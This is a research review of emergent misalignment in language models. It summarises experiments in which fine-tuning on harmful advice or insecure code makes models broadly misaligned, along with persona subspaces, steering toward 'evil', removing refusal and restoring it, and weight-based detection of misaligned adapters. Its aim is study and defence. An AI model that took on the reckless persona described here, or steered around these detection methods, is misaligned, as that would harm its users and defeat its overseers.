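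Style is a serious concern because it's similar across subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measures this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having the model read identical replies after different descriptions of the speaker. For each of four subjects, it builds one subspace for reckless versus careful speakers and another for differences in style. On a scale where 1 means identical, the character subspaces overlap by 0.51 across subjects and the style subspaces by 0.80, so a direction that carried only style could look even more widely shared than one that carried character. The parts of character and style that are common to all four subjects overlap by only 0.18, so in this model character isn't just style. Haseeb and Tahir didn't check their directions this way, and they acknowledge that these may encode style or content.

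### Shared location, direction and function

Two models may share a location, a direction or a function without sharing the other two. A head's location is its position in the network, such as the fourth head of layer 21. The same head could output one vector after medical training and quite a different one after financial training. Two models can also have the same direction in their residual streams even though different heads produced it.

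In one of Soligo and colleagues' model organisms, the misalignment came from a rank-one adapter, which can write only a single direction. That direction had a cosine of just 0.04 with the misalignment direction, and removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output reduced misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%. But the effects of the two directions grew more similar in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40, so those layers apparently turn what the adapter writes into something closer to the misalignment direction. Someone who searched the weights for changes along the misalignment direction would probably have overlooked the adapter.

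A shared direction can also have different functions in different models. Suppose later layers respond to the stream through the inner product r · h, where r is a list of numbers. Adding v then changes the response by r · v. If fine-tuning changes r, the same direction will have a different effect. We have to intervene and compare the results to establish a shared function, as Soligo and colleagues did when they ablated one organism's direction in another, and Haseeb and Tahir did when they exchanged the outputs of heads.

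*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that a shared location is weak evidence on its own. Li and Subramani searched five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters for the heads and MLPs that mattered for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. Removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. Both related and unrelated tasks had many components in common, especially MLPs. When the search was for single neurons instead, the difference rose to between 27 and 29 points, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

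The components found also depended on the search method. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' lists for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's lists for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The three heads in Haseeb and Tahir's lists could therefore recur partly because of the rating method, or because they are important for many purposes. One could check this by rating the heads in the same three organisms against a direction for an unrelated trait, such as formality. If the same three heads rated highest, they would probably be general-purpose heads involved in many changes of manner.

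## Was the shared structure there before the training?

Models trained on different kinds of bad advice may go wrong through the same parts because similar training builds similar structures in each of them. Or the original model may already contain the structure, and training only strengthens it. We can use narrow training to learn how the original model stored its values only in the second case, because in the first the training created the structure.

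### Two accounts of the spread

According to the inference account, pre-training gives a model an internal representation of who is writing a text. This helps with prediction, because someone who is reckless about medicine is likely to be reckless about money too. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifts the representation toward a reckless or malicious writer, which makes the examples more probable. Because the model uses the same representation on every subject, its behavior changes on all of them. Marks and colleagues give an account of this kind, in which post-training selects a character.

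The by-product account attributes the spread to a side effect of training, not to the writer. Training strengthens whatever helps produce the bad medical advice, and some of this also affects other behavior. For example, if the directions of two features overlap, strengthening one also strengthens the other.

Finding a relevant structure in the original model doesn't show which account is right, because overlaps between features would exist before fine-tuning too. Training a model on insecure code written for teaching is a better test. This should cause little spread if the inference account is right, but as much as usual under the simplest by-product account, because the code is the same. Betley and colleagues found little spread when they ran this control with GPT-4o, which favors the inference account unless that training simply changed the weights less.

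The accounts also lead to different predictions when a fixed amount of bad data covers four subjects instead of one. Bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad character, so the inference account predicts more misalignment. If broad misalignment is only a by-product of learning each narrow task, there is no reason to expect an increase.

### The same text from two speakers

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf looked for a representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model answered 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on each answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as someone who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once with a prompt that described the speaker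 as careful and helpful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations on its tokens must come from the description.

Nadaf averaged the residual stream over each answer and subtracted the careful version from the reckless one. With 24 layers and 12 questions, this gave 288 differences for each subject. The four directions that best summarize these differences form that subject's persona subspace. To compare two subspaces, one lines up their directions as closely as possible and averages the squared cosines of the four remaining angles:

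overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

Between subjects the overlap averaged 0.513, compared with 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for random subspaces in a stream of this width.

Overlap above chance is weak evidence, however, because subspaces built from different descriptions of the *topic* also overlapped by 0.455 across subjects. System prompts evidently affect the stream in similar ways whatever the user asks. Character's small overlap with style, noted earlier, and its even smaller overlap with topic are better evidence that the model represents character separately. But a model can represent a description of a speaker without acting on it, so the next tests involve training and intervention.

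### The first training step

Nadaf measured whether the very first step of fine-tuning pushes the model toward misalignment. The test used 195 pairs of replies to questions unrelated to the training data, each with one misaligned and one aligned reply. The margin for a pair is

M = log p(misaligned reply) − log p(aligned reply)

Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the slopes, so on a dataset D it points in the direction u = −sign(∇L_D). The inner product ∇M · u is the rate at which the step raises the margin M. The table gives the average cosine between ∇M and u.

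| First step on | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code as educational material | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary, harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.0317 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

Insecure code had a larger effect than the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of related questions. This favors the inference account, since both datasets contain the same code, but the difference is only about 7% of the effect they share. Harmless chat raised the margin more than insecure code did, so most of the effect has nothing to do with bad intent, and Nadaf doesn't know what causes it.

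The first step also predicted which groups of questions would shift most over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But first-step readings from one dataset predicted the effect of training on the other nearly as well, so they mainly identify questions on which the model is easy to shift. The models trained on insecure code also didn't write more misaligned answers than those trained on the educational version, as had been expected. Their rates were 1.8% to 5.2%, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. The first-step result therefore shows a slight sensitivity to intent that had no visible effect on the model's behavior.

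### Removing the subspace during training

If the spread depends on the persona subspace, a model that can't use the subspace during training shouldn't become broadly misaligned. Nadaf extracted a subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and removed it from the stream for every token throughout a harmful fine-tune. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned without the subspace. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%.

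The answers also became more coherent, so the removal didn't grossly damage the model. The persona subspace partly overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, but leaving that part in place didn't change the result. The random control is still a weakness. Four random directions out of 5,120 hold less than 0.1% of the stream's squared length on average, while the persona directions may hold much more, and Nadaf didn't run a control that removed an equally large share.

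A more serious problem is that the model also lost the narrow behavior it was supposed to learn. Nadaf had decided in advance that the model's score for this should fall by no more than 5 points out of 100, but it fell from 90.2 to zero. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned will lower it. We therefore can't treat the fall as a separate finding. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same removal, but that score has the same limitation.

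If the model had still given bad advice on the trained subject but behaved well elsewhere, that would have been good evidence that the spread runs through the subspace. Instead, the removal may have stopped the model from learning from the bad examples, and both accounts predict that a fault the model never learned won't spread. The inference account can also explain why the bad advice on the trained subject disappeared, since giving reckless advice on one subject is already part of being a reckless character. But the experiment doesn't distinguish between removing a store of bad values and removing the ability to represent a bad character.

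Ustaomeroglu and Qu came closer to the missing result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their penalty on 20 features of the original model left most of the narrow bad advice intact. This is better evidence that the spread uses something already in the model, although they needed a misaligned model to find the features.

### Adding it to the original model

Nadaf also added the leading persona direction to the stream of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. At five increasing strengths, 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers were misaligned. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent, and a random direction of the same length had no effect. So the original model contains a direction that is enough to produce broad misalignment.

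This doesn't show that fine-tuning uses the direction. The direction came from descriptions of a reckless and harmful writer, so we would expect it to make answers more reckless and harmful. The link to fine-tuning is partial, since removing the subspace while a misaligned model writes eliminates only about a third of its misalignment.

Such experiments also warrant caution because a vector's effect at one strength may be a poor guide to what it represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. This is less of a worry here because Nadaf's direction came from a contrast between two descriptions, not from a search for a vector with a particular effect, and because misalignment rose steadily with the direction's strength.

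### Why does the same removal fail in the weights?

In another experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight *gradients*, so that training couldn't change the weights in ways that write directly to it. This had no effect on misalignment, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% in a normal run. The model mostly kept its narrow behavior.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a matrix W receives an input x and adds Wx to the stream. The amount it writes along a persona direction q is q · Wx. If training changes the matrix by ΔW and the input by Δx, that amount changes by

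q · ΔW(x + Δx) + q · WΔx

Filtering the gradients makes the first term zero, but the second remains. Training can change earlier parts of the network so that an old, unchanged part of W writes more along q. Soligo and colleagues' rank-one adapter worked in a similarly indirect way.

The two removals weren't perfectly matched, since the activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the gradient runs only two. Still, the failure is an example of how we can find a value in the activations without knowing which weights to change. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of the gradient along the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned and the narrow score was 50.7. Training can therefore produce some misalignment by writing directly to the subspace, but it can also produce misalignment without doing so.

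### Does bad data on more subjects do more harm?

Training on bad financial advice raised Nadaf's margin on medical questions by 51 nats (natural-log units of probability), and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11 nats. The effect carried over between subjects in both directions, though this is only one pair of subjects.

To test the prediction about variety, Nadaf divided about 230,000 tokens of bad data among the four subjects. Training on this mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned replies by 128.2 nats. Adding together four adapters trained separately on the same amounts of data raised it by 115.6, and training on a harmless mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2. The bad mixture's increase was about 13 nats larger than either of these, as the inference account predicts. But the harmless mixture produced about nine-tenths of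 the same increase, and subtracting the change for aligned replies turns the advantage over the combined adapters into a deficit of 9.2 nats.

The written answers don't settle the question either. Training on the bad mixture led to 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. A mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%. Mixing subjects doesn't seem to reduce the harm, but the evidence that it increases the harm is weak.

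### Pre-training or post-training?

Nadaf's model had already been post-trained, and that training could have created the persona subspace, for instance by teaching the model to tell careful assistants from reckless ones. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for similar directions at 17 points during the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. A model at this stage doesn't follow instructions, so they gave it a description of a character called Alex, who was either harmful or harmless, and had it continue a story. They took the difference in average activations between the harmful and harmless versions as the direction for "evil".

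Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working direction after only 0.22% of pre-training. Directions from early in pre-training also made the finished, post-trained model more evil, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pre-training. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B. So post-training isn't needed to create a direction of this kind, though they studied different models from Nadaf and didn't extract the same subspace.

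Finding some shared structure before fine-tuning is unsurprising, because much of the pre-training text has villains in it, and a model has to represent them somehow to predict what they say. The claim that narrow fine-tuning uses this representation, rather than some accidental overlap, is more contentious.

### Overlapping features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, develop the by-product account mathematically. They start from the same sum of features that a sparse autoencoder uses, h ≈ Σ f_i d_i. Suppose that training on insecure code pushes the stream along the direction for insecure code:

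Δh ≈ α d_insecure

The strength of any other feature j then changes by

Δf_j ≈ d_j · Δh ≈ α(d_j · d_insecure)

For directions of length 1, the last inner product is a cosine. If a feature for toxic language has a cosine of 0.2 with the feature for insecure code, it gains a fifth as much strength as the insecure code feature does, even though none of the examples are toxic.

To test this, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most strongly associated with insecure code, with secure code and with toxic text. They then measured the cosine similarity between the code features and their nearest matches among the toxic ones. The table compares these similarities with the number of misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, none of the models gave any misaligned answers.

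| Model | Cosine, secure and toxic | Cosine, insecure and toxic | Misaligned after secure code | Misaligned after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the features for insecure code are closer to toxic features than those for secure code are. Within the Gemma family, a higher cosine goes with more misalignment. This pattern does not hold across families, since Llama has by far the highest cosine but fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. The cosines also cannot explain the effect of secure code, which produced 56 misaligned answers in the smallest Gemma model and none in the largest, although the two models have almost the same cosine.

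Minegishi and colleagues also mixed secure and insecure examples and removed the half closest to the toxic features. This reduced misaligned answers in Gemma-2 2B from 87 to 57, while removing a random half reduced them only to 84. But the method may have worked simply by identifying the insecure examples. When a language model judged which examples to remove, the result was almost as good, at 59. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational because they didn't change the distance between two features to see whether the spread changed.

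Their explanation of why the features are close also weakens the contrast with the inference account. They suggest that features that often occur in the same texts end up close together, and that discussions of insecure code in informal forums often contain hostile language. But if insecure code and hostility are close because the same people produce both, the overlap is information about the writer. The two accounts clearly differ only if training also strengthens features that have no meaningful connection.

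#### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Recent work on individual neurons bears on this question. A neuron is one number in the long list inside an MLP, and when active it adds a fixed vector to the stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily.

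If neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts, accidental overlap seems less likely to cause broad misalignment. But a neuron can still serve two purposes at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" when the subject is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is the Gospel writer. If training on questions about hacking tools weakened this neuron, it could also affect answers about the Bible.

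Minegishi and colleagues also studied features in the residual stream, not neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so there is more pressure to pack features together. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the stream but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that components with clear individual meanings can still interact in useless or harmful ways because they communicate through the stream. The neuron finding is therefore evidence against accidental overlap in neurons, but it doesn't refute the superposition account.

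### Which texts activate the features?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace the relevant features back to ordinary writing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and trained comparison models on good answers about the same subjects. As in GPT-4o, the harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and uncensored characters. It also weakened features for refusal and being an assistant.

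Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 made models misaligned when strengthened. Strengthening the most powerful one, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features, using the documents as a stand-in for the models' pre-training data, which isn't public. The top documents included descriptions of villains from fan sites, stories about domination and first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking or cynical writing on all sorts of subjects.

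If strengthening these features were enough to cause misalignment, training on the documents should cause it. Vetter and colleagues paired each document with a suitable user request, cleaned up its formatting and trained models to answer the request with the document. Across the three models they tested, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and the run with the highest rate also produced 32% incoherent answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new requests and replies inspired by the same documents, training on these led to as much as 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherent. New replies inspired by random documents led to only 4.0% in the model that reached 10.4%, so the content of the documents mattered as well as the format.

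This is hard to explain with the simplest by-product account. Training on unedited versions of the documents did strengthen the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but the models tended to produce something like web pages instead of misaligned answers. That failure is hard to interpret, though, because a model that can't answer coherently has little chance to show misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also can't tell whether the new replies worked because of their format or because a language model wrote them.

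They suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. A harmful answer to a user's question is evidence about whoever is answering, unlike a web page about a villain, which is evidence that its author writes about villains.

### A corrupted character or a miscast role?

Fine-tuning could make the model's usual Assistant character worse, or it could leave that character unchanged and make the model play a different one. In either case, the model would give bad advice.

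Several of Vetter and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that training put the model in the wrong role but left its original character intact. For example, in the Llama model trained on harmful medical answers, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. This could mean that the original character was still available, but a strong enough push toward polite, assistant-like text might also hide a corrupted character. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare individual neurons before and after training and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions from pre-training, which is compatible with both explanations.

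Researchers could ask a misaligned model to play a conscientious nurse and then ask it medical questions. If it answered as carefully as the original model did in the same role, fine-tuning hadn't corrupted every character. The test would need several roles, because a description of a conscientious nurse might be enough to produce careful answers, whatever fine-tuning had done to the Assistant.

The distinction affects how to read an interference matrix. If training makes one character worse, values that change together may depend on the same machinery within that character. If training switches characters, every value on which the two characters differ will change, whether or not those values share machinery.

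## What does adding and subtracting weights reveal?

Nadaf found a persona direction in the activations but couldn't use it to work out which weights to change, which is a reason to study the weights more directly. Models trained from the same original model have the same arrangement of weights, so a researcher can subtract one model's weights from another's, add the difference to a third model, or measure the angle between two differences.

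### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

Adding τ to the original model's weights gives the fine-tuned model. Adding half of τ moves the weights halfway there, and subtracting τ moves them in the opposite direction.

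"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes an experiment to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on toxic internet comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic, and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its size. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic.

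Ilharco and colleagues also added task vectors together, mostly in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With two vectors added, CLIP kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and with all eight it kept 91.2%. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, which the team guessed keeps the tasks from interfering with one another. The largest cosines were between similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

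### Why would arithmetic on weights work?

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the first-order formula for one training step also applies to whole task vectors. For two vectors A and B and a behavior with score s,

s(θ + A + B) ≈ s(θ) + A · ∇s + B · ∇s

The effects of the two vectors then add up, and subtracting a vector reverses its effect. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions a related condition for this arithmetic, which tends to work when the straight line between two fine-tuned models passes only through models that also perform well. This is common if both started from the same original model.

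*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested the linear explanation by replacing CLIP with its first-order approximation. In the smallest of three versions, adding all eight task vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% before fine-tuning to 57.1% in the approximation and 71.4% in the real model, so linearity explains only part of the gain.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the arithmetic depends on *weight disentanglement* instead, meaning that each vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. A vector for traffic signs may change the outputs for traffic signs in complicated, nonlinear ways, as long as it doesn't change the outputs for satellite photos. CLIP roughly has this property when the vectors are small, but a network with random weights doesn't, so the property must come from pre-training.

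Even a perfectly linear model could have a lot of interference. A vector trained on bad medical advice might reduce honesty about history by A · ∇s, regardless of which other vectors we added. An interference matrix records these side effects of single vectors. Two vectors have an *interaction* if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Papers on merging models often call this "interference" too, but two vectors can have large side effects without interacting.

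### Vectors from two opposite fine-tunes

An ordinary task vector contains everything that changed in training, including the length and format of replies. In 2025 Fierro and Roger proposed a way to remove some of this. They had a model answer simple questions under a system prompt asking for a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under a prompt asking for its opposite. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers, without the system prompts, and subtracted:

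w = θ₊ − θ₋

If both copies learned the same format and subject matter, the weight changes for these cancel. The remaining difference should mostly reflect the trait, but it also includes any difference in tone or length between the two sets of answers.

Adding or subtracting w changed sycophancy on questions quite unlike the training ones. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on the same questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. Fierro and Roger also trained a model on arithmetic problems where the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it on problems where the user was always wrong. Steering the weights again reduced the resulting sycophancy more effectively than steering the activations.

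The results for "evil" were similar. Activation steering carried over less well to multiple-choice questions that offered an ethical and an unethical option. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering also caused more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice.

In another experiment, they trained a model never to refuse grade-school math problems and then tried to restore its refusal of harmful requests phrased as math problems. A weight vector made from plainly harmful requests succeeded, while activation steering based on the same data failed. Mixing the refusals into the math training also worked surprisingly well, so restoring refusal doesn't require isolating it in a vector.

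This probably doesn't mean that these traits are better defined in the weights than in the activations, because the two methods differ in flexibility. Changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔWx to a layer's output, which depends on the input x, whereas ordinary activation steering adds the same vector whatever the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) works out when steering can imitate a small weight change and shows that the two can also express different functions. In a block that outputs x + F(x), fine-tuning changes only F(x), while steering after the block acts on the whole sum. Fierro and Roger also tested only one method of activation steering and checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests.

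### Do misaligned models move in an "evil" direction?

Fierro and Roger used the same kind of vector to look for misalignment without reading a model's answers. They made an "evil" weight vector from replies to personality questions and computed its cosine similarity with the task vectors of models trained either on datasets that cause emergent misalignment or on harmless control datasets. With a few odd exceptions, the cosine similarity separated the two groups.

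Soligo and colleagues' model organisms shared a direction in the residual stream. Here, the weight changes themselves were similar, even though personality questions have little in common with the narrow datasets.

The harmless controls are essential because even unrelated fine-tunes change the weights in similar ways. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) compared 500 adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and found that 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the information in them. Some overlap between an "evil" adapter and one for translation or arithmetic would therefore be unsurprising.

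A low cosine can also mislead. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares the weight changes of three misaligned models with the direction that would most quickly have made the original model favor misaligned replies. The cosines were only about 0.003, lower than for a single training step on harmless chat. The models became misaligned anyway, because a long training run can produce misalignment without following the direction that was steepest at the start. This may be less of a problem for Fierro and Roger, who compared one trained change with another, since two training runs may depart from the steepest direction in similar ways.

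The result may also depend on how the model was trained. Fierro and Roger used adapters because these worked better for detection than training all the weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the two methods had different effects in Qwen2.5-32B. Adapters trained on insecure code moved the activations toward a misalignment direction, but adapters trained on secure code did not. Training all the weights of the instruction-tuned model moved the activations *away* from this direction with either kind of code.

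Paul (2026) gives another warning in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some by training the model to prefer the harmful or the unhelpful reply in each of many pairs. A simple classifier given only the weight changes distinguished all the types of adapter perfectly, though on a test set of just 11 adapters. Its scores also rose with the rate at which models complied with harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.72).

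Then Paul tried the classifier on adapters built directly from activation-steering vectors, without any training. It rated each of them as less altered than any adapter trained on reversed preferences, even though models with the steering adapters could no longer write coherent text. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize the effects of one training method rather than bad values.

### How Zhu and colleagues measured interaction

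Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far the joint effect of two task vectors departs from the sum of their separate effects. They compared the models' logits, the scores that a model computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logits with each vector alone, the prediction for a model with both is

ℓ_add = ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ_base

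Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives the first a probability of 0.5. Adding either vector alone raises that probability to 0.8, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Adding logits means multiplying odds, so the prediction for both vectors together is 16:1, or a probability of 16/17 ≈ 0.94. If the merged model gives 0.7 instead, the vectors interact. Nonlinearity in one vector's own effect doesn't count as interaction, because the prediction uses the logits that each vector actually produced.

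To measure the gap across the whole vocabulary, Zhu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. They divided the gap by how far the merged model had moved from the original:

R = average JSD(merged, predicted) / average JSD(merged, original)

In the two-token example, a merged probability of 0.7 gives an R of about 250%, far more interaction than they found in practice. A merged probability of 0.87 gives about 9%, and 0.90 gives about 3%.

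#### Code, math and safety

In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on code, math, general instructions and safe replies to risky questions, using three random seeds for each. They rescaled the task vectors to equal length so that a pair wouldn't seem to interact less just because its vectors were small. Then they merged pairs at 36 combinations of strengths and compared predictions for the first token of the reply.

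On code prompts, R was 8.5% for code plus safety and 2.5% for code plus math, a contrast of six percentage points. On math prompts, the two pairs had almost the same R, about 3%. The table lists the contrast, in percentage points, for this model and others.

| Model | Math prompts | Code prompts | Instruction prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
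| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights trained | – | 4.4 | 3.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 4.9 | 5.3 | – |

The contrast on code and instruction prompts appeared in every model, including the one without adapters. Its absence on math prompts is less certain, because the 7B model showed a small contrast there, and so did the 1.5B model when the team scored whole answers to public math problems instead of first tokens.

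Before training adapters for two new tasks, summarization and translation, the team predicted that each would interact more with safety or instructions than with math. All eight comparisons came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only three did on math prompts alone. The eight results are weaker evidence than eight independent successes because the pairs share adapters. There were also only 12 ways to assign the original tasks to the predicted groups, so even the best fit could not give a p-value below 1/12, or about 0.083.

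#### What does a high ratio mean?

The team's reference cases suggest that R can be high even when two tasks don't conflict. When they paired each code vector with a random vector, R was 0.5% or less. They then paired code vectors from different random seeds, expecting little interaction because both had learned the same thing. The average R was 9.3%, higher than for code plus safety.

A plausible reason is that once one vector has made the model write code, a second vector with the same effect can't add that effect again. Code and safety may likewise interact because both adapters teach the model something similar, such as how to begin a reply. But merging two similar vectors also moves the model about twice as far in one direction, where its response may not be linear, and this confounds the comparison. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the 9.3% only as a rough upper reference point.

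Low interaction isn't evidence of separate storage. If a behavior's score equals a weight u and each vector raises u by 0.1, their effects add exactly, even though both vectors change the same weight.

### The training template

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on 60 public code prompts. With the prompts in their original form, the contrast between code plus safety and code plus math was 6.9 points. It shrank to 0.3 points when they put the same prompts into the template used to train the adapters, a fixed layout with headings for the instruction and the response. With another chat template, which the adapters had never seen, the contrast was 12.5 points, although the researchers had expected it to shrink again.

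A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), traced the shrinkage to the denominator of R. Inside the training template, the vectors changed the model's predictions about 13 times as much (a JSD of 0.32 instead of 0.025), while the interaction did not shrink. For example, an interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of the smaller JSD but only 0.6% of the larger.

Zhu and colleagues say that the template hides interference. That is fair if the question is whether the interaction exists, but R is also meant to measure how much the interaction matters relative to the vectors' other effects, and inside the template it is a small part. Experimenters should report R's numerator and denominator separately, and test values both inside and outside the training template.

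#### Does the interaction damage the merged model?

Apparently it does not. Zhu computed the interaction inside the residual stream as

c = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_base

where each h is the stream at the same layer with both vectors, one vector or neither. Subtracting c early in the 1.5B model achieved almost nothing. After removal at layer 3 or 8, later layers rebuilt it to at least 99% of its size and in nearly the same direction. Removing it near the output did make the model's predictions more additive.

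Zhu then merged vectors at strengths where the model's coding ability collapsed. Removing c restored none of the lost ability in the 1.5B model and at most 4% in a 7B model. The damage must therefore come mainly from the vectors' separate effects, which an interference matrix measures. The matrix has no entries for interactions, but this omission is less worrying now, at least for these merges.

### Why is the angle between two vectors a poor guide?

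Near-perpendicular vectors can interact strongly. Suppose a behavior's score is s = u · a, where both weights start at 1. One vector raises u by 1 and the other raises a by 1, so their cosine is zero. Either vector alone raises the score from 1 to 2. If their effects simply added, applying both would give 3, but it gives 2 × 2 = 4. The two vectors that each raised the single weight u had a cosine of 1 but did not interact.

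For small vectors, the interaction in a score is approximately

A · (H B)

where H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how much the slope for one weight changes when another weight changes. The numerator of the cosine is just A · B, as if every weight affected only its own slope, and all by the same amount. H also depends on the prompt, while the cosine doesn't. The code and safety vectors have one cosine between them, so it can't explain why they interact much more on code prompts than on math prompts.

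The measurements are consistent with this. In the companion study, the cosine between weight vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the interaction across nine task pairs that Zhu had not used to set up the comparison. The correlation was higher for the size of c in the residual stream, at about 0.65, but nine pairs are too few for either figure to be reliable.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) also found that angles were weak predictors of how well merged adapters performed in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But the merged models answered only about 0.5% and 1.2% of the questions correctly, which left so little performance to predict that the test could hardly have shown a strong relationship.

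To first order, a task vector's side effect on another behavior depends on the angle between the vector and that behavior's gradient, not on the angle between two task vectors.

### Do different models learn the same task vector?

If several models changed in the same way when they learned honesty, we might suspect that honesty has a natural location in all of them. But we can't check this by directly comparing the weights of models that were pre-trained separately. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with all their connections, rearranges the model's list of weights but leaves its behavior exactly the same, so neuron 7 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another.

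Copying a task vector to an independently trained model does almost nothing, as *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) found in CLIP and the language model T5. Filtering the vector by the signs of the receiving model's gradients recovered much of the benefit, but then part of the information about which weights to change comes from the receiving model. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) translated vectors from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and obtained modest gains.

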